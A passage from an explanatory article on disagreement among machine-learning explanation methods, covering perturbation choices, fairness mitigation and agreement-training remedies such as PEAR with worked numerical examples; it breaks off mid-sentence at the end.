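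Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)),

where a is a noisy copy of the input x, Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each noisy feature with the output.

The proof is short for a single feature with noise variance σ². C-LIME draws the best-fitting line through the points (a, f(a)), and the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance divided by the variance, cov(a, f(a))/σ². SmoothGrad returns the average of the derivative f′(a). Let p(a) be the density of the noisy copies, whose own derivative is −p(a)·(a − x)/σ². Integration by parts then gives

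∫ f′(a)·p(a) da = ∫ f(a)·[(a − x)/σ²]·p(a) da = cov(a, f(a))/σ².

The boundary term vanishes because the normal density falls off so fast. This identity is Stein's lemma, and Agarwal and colleagues use its version for several features. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1 with σ = 1, both methods give 6, while the plain gradient gives 3. In the worked example, both methods give (3, 1, 4.5).

They tested the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data with 2 features, Polish company bankruptcies with 15, and online shopping sessions with 11. The average distance between the two methods' scores shrank as the number of perturbations grew, and the methods had essentially converged by about 100 perturbations, far fewer than the theoretical bounds required. The methods converged more slowly with wider noise, and more slowly on a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than on one with 96%.

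This is the clearest case in which reducing estimation error brings agreement, and it depends on how much the methods share. Both use the same noise around the same input, describe the model with a linear function, and return rates of change. C-LIME omits LIME's distance weights and coefficient penalty, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary LIME. The theorem covers only one pair of methods under matched settings, which is too narrow a basis for Galinkin's suggestion that methodology is, on average, not a meaningful way to tell explanation methods apart.

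Restoring the penalty breaks the equality. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, added to the average squared error, Agarwal and colleagues show that C-LIME's target becomes

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)),

where I is the identity matrix. LIME's usual penalty fades as the sample grows, because it is added to the total squared error, but this one remains with unlimited samples. If every feature has the same noise variance and the features' noise is independent, the penalty shrinks all the scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. Otherwise it can reorder them. Suppose that in the worked example x1 and x2 have a noise variance of 1, x3 has 0.25, and λ is 0.25. C-LIME's scores fall from (3, 1, 4.5) to (2.4, 0.8, 2.25), and x1 overtakes x3. SmoothGrad still returns (3, 1, 4.5).

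### More accuracy and less agreement

Shapley values and occlusion show the opposite case. Both are exact in the worked example, and their rank correlation is still −0.5.

Sampling error can even hide this conflict. If someone estimates the Shapley values from a single random order, their rank correlation with occlusion averages 0. With ten orders, 17% of runs rank x3 first, as occlusion does, and the correlation in those runs is 0.5. With more orders, such runs disappear and the correlation settles at −0.5. Taking more samples therefore makes the Shapley values more accurate but, on average, reduces their agreement with occlusion.

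Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled and still found disagreements on real data, which also suggests that estimation error is rarely the whole problem.

### More realistic perturbations

More samples can't correct distortion from unrealistic perturbations. The usual repair is to fill in absent features with values from real data.

Take again the lender's formula 3·x1 + 10·max(0, x1 − x2) and the applicant with 2 years in her job and 5 years of work in total. A zero baseline gave her an impossible combination of values, and conditional treatment fixes this by drawing only on real applicants. Suppose that applicants have on average spent half their working years in their current job, and that the average time in the current job is 4 years.

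| Known features | Output with a zero baseline | Average output for real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 12 |
| years in job | 26 | 6 |
| total years | 0 | 7.5 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

With the zero baseline, occlusion gives (6, −20) and Shapley values give (16, −10). The two methods differ by 10 on each feature and rank different features first. After the repair, occlusion gives (−1.5, 0) and Shapley values give (−3.75, −2.25). The gap falls to 2.25 on each feature, and both methods rank years in the job first. However, the repair also changes what the attributions explain, from why this applicant scores 6 rather than zero to why she scores 6 rather than the average of 12.

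More realistic perturbations can move the targets of two methods closer together or further apart, depending on the model and the data. For the lender whose formula uses income and ignores house value, occlusion and Shapley values agree under marginal treatment but not under conditional treatment, because house value carries information about income.

A user can avoid relying on one arbitrary baseline by averaging the scores over many baselines from the training data, which Sarpong and Commey list as an expected baseline. Suppose half the baselines in the worked example are (0, 0, 0) and half are (0, 0, 1). The averaged Shapley values are (3, 3, 1.25) and the averaged occlusion scores are (3, 4, 2.25). The difference between the methods falls from 2 to 1 on both x2 and x3, because these features don't interact when the baseline has x3 at 1.

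### Five replacements in a flood detector

Even within one method, the choice of replacement can reverse an explanation. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a network that marks each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They used about 450 hand-labelled 512 × 512-pixel images from eleven floods, split 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets.

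Schlegel and Hänsch use a form of occlusion. The method replaces one patch of the image and measures how far the network's average probability of water falls across the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. A positive score means that the patch supported the prediction. They varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them, but kept the network the same.

The table gives the typical scores for one group of images, those with plenty of water, mainly in wide rivers.

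| Replacement | New content of the patch | Scores for water | Scores for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | the lowest pixel value | mostly positive, but lower than for background | mostly positive |
| Class mean | the average background value | positive | negative |
| Local random value | one value typical of the surroundings | like the class mean, more scattered | like the class mean, more scattered |
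| Patch substitution | a patch from another image | positive, with a sharper contrast | negative, with a sharper contrast |
| Pixel shuffling | the same pixels in random order | negative | positive |

When the class mean replaces the original pixel values, water supports the prediction and background counts against it. Shuffling the pixels reverses both signs for the same images and network. The class mean removes the dark signal of water, while shuffling keeps the pixel values but destroys their arrangement, so the highest scores from shuffling follow the shoreline.

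The replacement value needs to suit the data. Water looks dark on radar, so the channel minimum, which is the lowest pixel value, resembles water, and using it to replace dry land adds a false patch of flood. The high scores for background partly measure the network's response to this false flood.

Patch substitution uses real data, but the image isn't realistic if the patch is in the wrong place. Schlegel and Hänsch judged that patch substitution moved the images further from what the network had learned than any other replacement did. Its averaged results resembled those of the class mean and the local random value. They attribute this to the large amount of background in the dataset, which means that most random patches and values are background too. The agreement among these three replacements therefore isn't independent confirmation, because they all mostly substitute background.

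Patch size also affected the scores. Schlegel and Hänsch compared patches about 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, as squares or as irregular segments that follow the image. Smaller patches got smaller scores, because a smaller change to the image moves the prediction less. A large square over a narrow river gives the water and its banks a single score. Covering an image without overlap takes 16 of the largest squares or 4,096 of the smallest, so finer detail requires far more computation.

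To check faithfulness, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted regions from highest to lowest score and tracked how well the predicted water still overlapped with the labelled water. If the highest-scoring regions drive the prediction, the overlap should fall sharply at first, then level off, and perhaps rise again once the deletions reach regions that counted against the prediction. They expect such a curve to have a medium area under it. A large area suggests that deleting the top-ranked regions reduced the overlap only a little. Excluding very cloudy images left 44 test images. The area was typically above 0.7 for the channel minimum. For pixel shuffling, it ranged from about 0.3 in images with little or fragmented water to nearly 0.7 in images with large bodies of water. No single replacement was the most faithful throughout.

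This test may favour class-mean explanations, because it deletes water by filling it with the average background value of the image, much as the class-mean replacement does. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried filling deleted regions with random noise, but the network mistook the noisy regions for water. They also warn that pixel shuffling can do well for the wrong reason. It breaks up the boundaries of small, fragmented patches of water, which makes the water look important even if the network is mainly reacting to the broken edges.

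The benchmark covers one network, one dataset and one explanation method. Schlegel and Hänsch compared the replacements through maps, histograms and deletion curves, but did not measure whether a repair changed the agreement between explanation methods. Their results therefore show that perturbation choices can cause conflicts, but not how much of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP, for example, a better choice would remove. Measuring that would require computing the two methods' agreement on the same predictions before and after applying the same repair to both. It would also require a separate check of faithfulness, since two methods can agree simply because they use the same unrealistic replacement.

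## Removing social bias from the data or the model

Unlike extra samples or better perturbations, bias mitigation usually changes the model that the methods explain. In the title of *The disagreement dilemma in explainable AI*, Bhardwaj and Parashar (2025) ask whether bias reduction can "bridge the gap". The title could refer to several kinds of bias, and it isn't evidence for either answer. For social bias, the question is whether explanation methods agree more about a model after a developer has made it treat groups more equally.

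### Two fairness criteria

Let Ŷ be the model's decision (1 for approval), Y the true outcome (1 for someone who would repay) and G the person's group. Demographic parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Equalised odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Models rarely satisfy either criterion exactly, so researchers measure the gap between groups. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would repay. Suppose a lender approves 54 of the 60 repayers and 8 of the 40 defaulters in group A, and 28 of the 40 repayers and 6 of the 60 defaulters in group B. It approves 62% of group A and 34% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 28 percentage points. Among repayers the approval rates are 90% and 70%, and among defaulters they are 20% and 10%. The equalised odds gap is usually defined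 as the larger of these two differences, which is 20 points here.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, argue that demographic parity rarely suits medicine or criminal justice, because the groups often differ in the outcome the model predicts. For a screening test they prefer equalised odds, since missing a disease is the main danger and the test should catch it equally often in every group. They add that COMPAS met one fairness criterion but failed another. At any given score, similar shares of Black and other defendants went on to reoffend, but the error rates differed by race.

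### Reweighing and adversarial debiasing

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts. It takes four steps:

1. Count the examples with each combination of group and outcome.
2. Calculate how many there would be if group and outcome were unrelated and the totals stayed the same.
3. Divide the second number by the first to get the weight.
4. Train the model as usual, but multiply each example's error by its weight.

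For the 200 loan applicants, the calculation is short:

| Group and outcome | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| A, defaults | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| B, repays | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| B, defaults | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |

In the weighted data, half of each group repays, so group membership alone no longer helps predict repayment. But the decisions can still be unequal. If some feature identified every repayer perfectly, the retrained model would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, as before.

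Adversarial debiasing changes the training itself. It adds a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess a person's group from the first model's output. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The first model makes its predictions, with an average error L.
2. The adversary guesses each person's group from those predictions, with an average error M.
3. The adversary adjusts its constants to make M smaller.
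4. The first model adjusts its constants to make L − α·M smaller.

The last step rewards the first model for predicting well and for making the adversary fail, and α sets the weight on making the adversary fail. If even the best adversary can do no better than chance, the output carries no information about the group, so the model satisfies demographic parity. To aim for equalised odds instead, a developer also gives the adversary each person's true outcome. The output then only has to be uninformative about the group among people with the same outcome.

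Neither procedure contains a term for how features interact or how an explanation method handles absent features, so any change in agreement is a side effect. For some models, agreement can't change. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, and occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values already agree exactly on that sum if they share a fixed baseline. Reweighing the training data changes the feature weights, but the model still computes a weighted sum, so the methods still agree exactly.

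### A protected attribute in the worked example

Suppose x3 in the worked example is the protected attribute, equal to 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The original formula, 3·x1 + x2·x3 + 0.5·x3, then gives a member x2 + 0.5 more points than a non-member with the same x1 and x2. For the person at (1, 4, 1), the difference is 4.5 points. A developer could change the formula in several ways.

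| Model | Points for membership | Gradient | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·x1 + x2·x3 + 0.5·x3 | 4.5 | (3, 1, 4.5) | (3, 4, 4.5) | (3, 2, 2.5) |
| 3·x1 + x2·x3 | 4 | (3, 1, 4) | (3, 4, 4) | (3, 2, 2) |
| 3·x1 + x2 | 0 | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |
| 3·x1 + 0.5·x3 | 0.5 | (3, 0, 0.5) | (3, 0, 0.5) | (3, 0, 0.5) |

Dropping only 0.5·x3 removes the term that visibly rewards membership, but the product still rewards it. The methods also agree less. If tied features share their average rank, the rank correlation between occlusion and Shapley values falls from −0.5 to −1, and the gradient's correlation with each falls from 0.5 to 0.

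The model 3·x1 + x2 uses x2 for everyone the way the original formula used it for members. Occlusion and Shapley values now both give (3, 4, 0), because the model no longer has an interaction to divide among the features. The gradient still ranks x1 first, and its rank correlation with the other two is 0.5, the same as in the original model.

Deleting the product instead, as in the last row, removes the interaction and makes all three methods agree, but the model is still biased because it adds 0.5 points for group membership.

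A formula without x3 can still produce unequal results. If members of the group average 4 on x2, everyone else averages 2, and x1 is equal, the third model gives members 2 points more on average. Anderson and Visweswaran describe the corresponding legal distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more.

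Popoola and Sheppard propose a fairness criterion for the explanations themselves. Among people who are alike in every relevant feature, the distribution of explanations should not depend on group membership. The original formula fails because its Shapley values are (3, 2, 2.5) for a member with x1 = 1 and x2 = 4, but (3, 0, 0) for a matching non-member. The third model passes under both methods, since its Shapley values are (3, 4, 0) for both people and its gradient scores are (3, 1, 0) for both. Two methods can therefore each satisfy the criterion and still disagree about everyone.

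### Shapley rankings before and after mitigation

Anderson and Visweswaran used three real datasets to compare SHAP rankings from models trained with and without a fairness constraint. Race was the protected attribute in each. The first dataset covers urinary tract infections in children aged two or younger, the second is COMPAS, and the third covers major bleeding in patients who take anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a neural network.

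Their mitigation method, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model repeatedly. After each round it shifts the weights of the training examples to counter whatever equalised odds gap remains, and at the end it combines the resulting models. The gaps shrank considerably where they had been large:

| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 0.294–0.536 | 0.033–0.159 |
| COMPAS | 0.309–0.401 | 0.029–0.065 |
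| Bleeding | 0.002–0.077 | 0.002–0.044 |

Anderson and Visweswaran ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over everyone in the test data. They calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings before and after mitigation.

| Model | Infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
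| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Mitigation barely changed the logistic regression's ranking of the seven features. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.96, equivalent to swapping two neighbouring features. The neural networks' rankings changed most. The size of the change also varied by race. For the infection network, the correlation was 0.57 among Black children and 0.75 among other children. Across all models and groups, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.97.

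The correlations are a better guide to these changes than the paper's significance marks, which exaggerate some of them. Anderson and Visweswaran test the hypothesis that the two rankings are uncorrelated, and when the test fails to reject it, they mark the rankings as significantly different. But a failure to reject may only mean that there are too few features to detect a correlation. They mark the rankings of the 7 infection features, which have a correlation of 0.89, but not those of the 210 bleeding features, which have a correlation of 0.76.

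As the infection network became fairer, its recall (the share of real infections it detects) fell from 53% to 1.5%. A model that gives nearly every child a negative result makes almost the same errors in every racial group, which is enough to bring its equalised odds gap close to zero. The correlation of 0.61 is therefore between the rankings of a working model and a model that detects almost nothing. On the bleeding data, accuracy hardly changed.

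None of these figures measures disagreement between explanation methods. Anderson and Visweswaran used one version of SHAP for each type of model: KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, TreeSHAP for the two kinds of trees, and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation, for the neural network. Determining whether two methods had come to agree more would require a second method's scores for the same predictions.

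A change in one method's ranking doesn't show whether mitigation changed the agreement between methods. Suppose LIME and SHAP both rank income, debt and age in that order before mitigation, and both reverse the order afterwards. Each method's before-and-after correlation is −1, but the two methods agree perfectly both times. Agreement can also change while one method's ranking stays the same. When the developer drops 0.5·x3 from the worked example, the gradient ranking stays x3, x1, x2, but its correlation with the Shapley ranking falls from 0.5 to 0.

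### Saliency maps after debiasing

Researchers can see the effect of mitigation more directly in image classifiers, because they can mark the part of the picture that carries the protected attribute. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*, did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained a network to recognise smiling, using images chosen so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. The test images had no such correlation.

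They explained the predictions with integrated gradients and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and keeps its total constant. They drew a rectangle around the usual position of the necktie and measured the share of the map's total relevance inside it. They also measured how much the relevance inside the rectangle decreased after debiasing, and for what fraction of the pixels.

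The results depended on the kind of mitigation:

- Threshold adjustment, which changes only how high a score must be for a "yes", left the maps the same.
- Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished network with a fairness objective, moved relevance out of the rectangle. One version also achieved the best equalised odds. The average maps still looked broadly like the originals.
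- Concept removal finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to neckties and intervenes along it. It changed the maps most, and one version removed nearly all relevance from the rectangle in three of the four combinations of necktie and smile.

Adjusting the decision threshold may make the network's decisions fairer, but it doesn't change the network's score. Both methods explain that score, so any disagreement between them stays exactly the same. This doesn't hold for explanations of the final yes-or-no decision, because moving the threshold changes the function being explained.

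Concept removal improved equalised odds even though it has no fairness objective, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improving fairness removes relevance from the protected region, and vice versa. The evidence supports this for an attribute that the researchers deliberately tied to the label and that occupies a fixed part of the image, unlike age or skin colour.

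They reached the same conclusions with maps from two methods but didn't measure how well the maps agreed with each other. Agreement about one rectangle is weak evidence of agreement about the rest of the image. Both methods could show the necktie's share of relevance falling from 30% to 5%, while one places the remaining 95% on the mouth and the other on the hair.

*A Fairness-Aware and Bias-Resilient XAI Framework for Equitable Financial Decision-Making* reports a higher interpretability score after bias mitigation. The score rose because simple models imitated the original more closely, the lists of reasons became shorter and the attributions became more stable. This result also doesn't show that explanation methods agree more, since two methods can each be perfectly stable and still contradict one another.

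### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

A model that treats groups equally can still have explanations that fit one group worse. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* tested each explanation method on 27 combinations of quality measure, model and dataset, and counted how often quality differed significantly between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) did a similar count for gender, but included only differences that were both statistically significant and considerable in size. The two counts gave very different results for the same methods.

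| Method | *Fairness via Explanation Quality* | *Gender Bias in Explainability* |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 33.3% | 49% |
| SHAP | 29.6% | 59% |
| Gradient | 22.2% | 51.3% |
| LIME | 11.1% | 57% |

Integrated gradients has the most frequent gaps in the first column and the least frequent in the second. Group gaps in explanation quality are evidently common, but no method is reliably better or worse than the others. The percentages depend on the datasets and quality measures chosen, and small gaps reach significance more easily in larger datasets.

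The choice of quality measure can also determine the result in advance. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* measures fidelity, the share of a model's predictions that the explanation reproduces. SHAP had 100% fidelity, with no gap between groups, on all four datasets because SHAP values always add up to the prediction. This doesn't show that SHAP divides the prediction among the features equally well for everyone. LIME doesn't guarantee a match with the prediction, and its fidelity for one logistic regression was 82.7%.

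Removing the protected attribute from a model can narrow or widen the gap in LIME's fidelity between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* tested this in simulations with known causes. In one, group membership affected the outcome only through another feature, and the training data covered 20% of the disadvantaged group's range on that feature. The gap was 4.46 percentage points for a neural network that used group membership and 0.84 for one that didn't.

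In another simulation, the same feature affected the outcome differently in each group. When the difference was large, the gap was 5.92 points for the network with group membership and 27.63 points for the network without it. According to the paper, a model should include group membership when it changes how the outcome arises. Deleting the attribute to make a model fairer can therefore make its explanations much less accurate for one group.

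On real census data with equal numbers of men and women, leaving out gender narrowed the gap slightly, from 7.8 to 6.7 points for a neural network and from 6.3 to 4.6 for a logistic regression. Gender also changed the relationship between working hours and income in these data, so the second simulation would have predicted a wider gap. The simulations show what can happen but don't give developers a rule for new datasets.

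A developer can also correct the explanation method. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* fits LIME's linear model with Just Train Twice, a procedure that fits the model once, finds the points with large errors and fits it again with more weight on those points. According to *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, this procedure helped for neural networks on the income, college admissions and healthcare data, but not on the recidivism data.

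These gaps matter for disagreement because an explanation that fits the model poorly can differ from another method's for that reason alone. If LIME is less accurate for women, it may also conflict with an exact method more often for women. Closing the gap reduces those conflicts only if LIME improves for women and the two methods estimate the same quantity. The gap can also close because fidelity for men falls, for example from 95% to the same 85% as for women.

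### Models that predict alike and are explained differently

Reweighing and adversarial debiasing both require more training, and training alone can change an explanation. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how much explanations differ between models that make the same prediction. The study used 24 datasets and five types of model: logistic regression, random forests and three kinds of boosted trees. It compared SHAP values only for cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the test data.

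In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features. On census data, XGBoost and logistic regression had different top three features for 199 of 200 people. XGBoost's explanations usually included marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression included years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore flag one model and not the other, even though both made the same predictions for these people.

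This is a difference between models under one method, so it isn't disagreement in the sense that Krishna and colleagues measured. It still matters for any before-and-after comparison, because a new model can have different explanations even without a fairness constraint. The 76.8% is higher than ordinary retraining would produce, because it comes from comparing different types of model. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. The models also only had to predict the same class, so one could give it a probability of 51% and the other 99%.

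Retraining one type of model is the closer parallel. When Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost on the same data with different random seeds, the SHAP rankings were identical. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that random variation in training plays no part. But XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model each time. Neural networks start from random weights, and pairs of them had an average correlation of only 0.55, with 34.4% of comparisons below 0.5.

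Neural networks also showed the largest changes in Anderson and Visweswaran's results, so some of the change from 1 to 0.61 or 0.67 may be due to retraining. Subtracting one study's figures from the other's wouldn't show how much, because Thackshanaramana compared explanations of single predictions, while Anderson and Visweswaran compared averages over everyone in the test data, which should vary less. Retraining the same network on the same data without the fairness constraint would show how much is due to retraining.

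### How to test whether mitigation brings agreement

A sound test needs at least two explanation methods, a mitigated model and a control model that has gone through the same training without mitigation. The quantity of interest is

effect of mitigation = average agreement on mitigated models − average agreement on control models,

where agreement means agreement between two methods about the same prediction by the same model. Suppose LIME and SHAP have an average rank correlation of 0.40 on the original model, 0.55 on the mitigated one and 0.52 on the control. A before-and-after comparison would credit mitigation with an increase of 0.15, but the comparison with the control gives 0.03. If several control models ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, even the 0.03 could be chance.

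The control has to match the mitigation method. For reweighing, it is a model retrained with all weights equal to 1. For adversarial fine-tuning, it is a network given the same extra training on the same images with α set to 0. Sztukiewicz and colleagues compared their debiased networks with the network before this extra training, so they can't separate the effect of the fairness objective from the effect of further training.

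The test would then run as follows:

1. Choose the methods, their settings, the baseline and the agreement measures before training any models. Keep them fixed, and explain the same people each time.
2. Train pairs of mitigated and control models, with a shared random seed for each pair and a new seed for the next.
3. Check on held-out data that the fairness gap has narrowed and that the model still predicts well.
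4. Increase the number of samples until each method's estimation error is small compared with the differences between methods.
5. Calculate the agreement between the methods for every person and every model, then average the difference between mitigated and control models over the pairs.

SHAP software often takes its baseline, the reference distribution, from the training data, which some mitigation methods alter. If the baseline changes along with the model, any change in agreement may come from the new baseline rather than the new model. Reweighing raises the same problem if the software applies the new weights to its reference data.

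Studies should estimate uncertainty from the variation between pairs of models, where each pair has one mitigated model and one control. Explaining a single pair's predictions for 10,000 people gives a very precise estimate of the difference between those two models, but it doesn't show whether another pair would differ in the same direction.

Mitigation can also raise agreement by making a model simpler. The infection network that detected almost nothing would be an extreme case, since a model with nearly constant output has few interactions for explanation methods to divide among features. A useful second control would be a model simplified to the same accuracy without a fairness constraint. If agreement rises as much on that model, fairness was not the reason. Measuring the strength of the interactions in all three models would directly test whether simplification accounts for the rise.

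Finally, studies should report results separately for each group, because an average could hide a rise in agreement for one group and a fall for another. They should also separate people whose decisions changed after mitigation from people whose decisions did not. Someone who was refused a loan before mitigation and approved afterwards needs a different explanation, whichever method produces it. A difference in agreement between the mitigated and control models is therefore easier to interpret among people whose decisions stayed the same.

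## Remedies that act on the disagreement directly

Some remedies address disagreement between explanation methods directly, whereas bias mitigation changes it only as a side effect. These remedies change the model, change what the methods explain, or merge conflicting explanations into one.

### Training a model for agreement

Developers can make agreement part of a network's training. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this with PEAR, short for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. PEAR trains the network to minimise

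(1 − λ)·(prediction error) − λ·[μ·s + (1 − μ)·p],

where s and p are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between two methods' scores for a training example. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation here compares the features' ranks by size, ignoring signs. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters compared with accuracy, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a slip.)

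Neither Spearman nor Pearson correlation captures every difference between two explanations. In one of the paper's examples, two explanations have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. Ranks also change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient for training, and PEAR replaces them with a smooth approximation.

The loss uses the gradient and integrated gradients because training needs differentiable methods. Schwarzschild et al. describe integrated gradients as the average gradient along a path, without multiplying by each feature's change along that path. In that form, both methods return rates and agree exactly on a linear model. With the multiplication, they could differ even on a linear model, as in the investment example.

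The worked example shows how this loss can simplify a model. Suppose training can shrink the coefficient c in the formula 3·x1 + c·x2·x3 + 0.5·x3. The gradient is then (3, c, 4c + 0.5), and the average gradient along the path from zero is (3, c/2, 2c + 0.5). At c = 1, the gradient ranks x3 first and the average gradient ranks x1 first. At c = 0.6, they are (3, 0.6, 2.9) and (3, 0.3, 1.7), and both rank x1 first, x3 second and x2 last. Occlusion, with (3, 2.4, 2.9), and Shapley values, with (3, 1.2, 1.7), also give this ranking, although neither is in the loss. But the output has fallen from 7.5 to 5.9, so if 7.5 was the right answer, the model is now off by 1.6.

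Schwarzschild and colleagues tested PEAR on three tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome and six or seven features. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives their accuracy on test data, with μ = 0.75 wherever PEAR was used.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
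| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

On California Housing, setting λ to 0.5 raised pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, a pair not included in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%. The initial 56% was only slightly above the 50% expected from random orderings. The paper reports gains, some of them modest, for every pair of methods it evaluated and on all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures.

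The paper counts a loss of accuracy as acceptable if the network still beats logistic regression, since otherwise a developer might as well use the simpler model. On California Housing, the λ = 0.5 network loses about half of its lead over logistic regression. With Pearson correlation alone (μ = 0), its accuracy drops to 80.3%, below logistic regression. The best μ also varies between datasets and measures, so developers have two more settings to tune.

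Part of the gain in agreement may come from longer training, since networks with λ at 0 or 0.25 trained for 30 epochs and those with higher λ trained for 50. Training a network with λ = 0 for 50 epochs would separate the effect of λ from that of longer training.

### Linearity and uninformative explanations

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether PEAR raises agreement merely by making the network more linear. They took flat slices of the input space, each through three random data points, fitted a linear function to the network's score on each slice, and measured the average error of the fit. The error fell as λ rose, so the networks did become more linear. They then trained networks without PEAR but with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. On the Electricity data, this reduced the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement, so they concluded that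 linearity alone is not enough.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the error depends on the size of the network's scores, which weight decay tends to shrink. Halving every score halves the error of the linear fit, but it doesn't change any ranking or the strength of any interaction relative to the rest of the model. Dividing the error by the spread of the scores would show whether weight decay had made the network more linear.

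Agreement could also rise because the explanations had become uninformative. To check for this, the team doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then counted how often at least one random feature appeared in a method's top five. Ranking the features at random would produce this result more than 98% of the time. On Electricity and Bank Marketing, PEAR lowered the rate or left it unchanged for every method. For SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, it fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. On California Housing, the rate rose for five of the six methods, with the largest increase for SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4%.

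Schwarzschild et al. conclude that PEAR does not corrupt the explanations. The results support this for two of the datasets. The results on California Housing, where increasing agreement also reduced accuracy the most, suggest that a developer should repeat the check on new data.

### Choosing among models and features

A developer who has several equally accurate models can choose one on which explanation methods agree instead of retraining. Suppose x3 is 1 for everyone in the worked example's data. The formulas 3·x1 + x2·x3 + 0.5·x3 and 3·x1 + x2 + 0.5 then make identical predictions, so they are equally accurate. With a zero baseline, occlusion and Shapley values disagree about the first formula but both give (3, 4, 0) for the second.

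*EXAGREE* (2024) starts from a set of models with similar performance and selects the one that scores highest on "stakeholder-machine agreement", a single measure that combines faithfulness with plausibility to stakeholders. A mask-based network produces the attributions, and a smooth version of sorting ranks them, so that a gradient-based method can search the set. On six real datasets, the paper reports gains in faithfulness, plausibility and fairness with no loss of accuracy.

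An explanation can match stakeholders' expectations even when another method contradicts it. A loan officer who expects income to matter most may find a model whose SHAP values rank it first, while occlusion still ranks debt higher. Selecting a model because its explanations seem plausible also carries the same risk that participants in Krishna and colleagues' study took when they picked explanations by intuition. However, those participants were choosing between explanations of the same network, whereas a developer who selects a different model also changes how the lender makes decisions. If the new model really does rely less on race, an explanation that gives race less weight is correct.

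Removing features before training is a cruder way to change the model. The removed feature may be part of an interaction, or one of two features that carry the same information. If the lender who records income and house value drops house value, marginal and conditional treatment both give income the full score of 3.

Removing a feature that matters can make the model much less accurate. Suppose x3 in the worked example is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest, regardless of their x1 and x2. The best model without x3 is then 3·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25. This formula has no interactions, so occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give (3, 2) when x1 = 1 and x2 = 4, using a zero baseline. But the model predicts 5.25 for everyone with these values, when the right answer is 7.5 for half of them and 3 for the other half.

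Removing features also inflates some agreement measures. When the top five features are compared (k = 5), cutting a table from 20 features to 7 raises the feature agreement expected by chance from 0.25 to 0.71. A study of feature selection therefore needs rank correlation or pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels don't depend on the number of features.

### Explaining the model region by region

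Retraining is often impossible because the model is already in use or belongs to someone else. Regional explanations leave the model unchanged and instead change which cases a method compares the input with.

In the worked example, the interaction disappears wherever x3 is constant. With x3 = 1 the formula becomes 3·x1 + x2 + 0.5, and with x3 = 0 it becomes 3·x1. Both are additive. Suppose the data contain every combination of x1 = 0 or 1, x2 = 0 or 4, and x3 = 0 or 1 equally often, and the methods use these data as their reference distribution with marginal treatment. For the input (1, 4, 1), restricting the reference to cases with x3 = 1 brings complete agreement:

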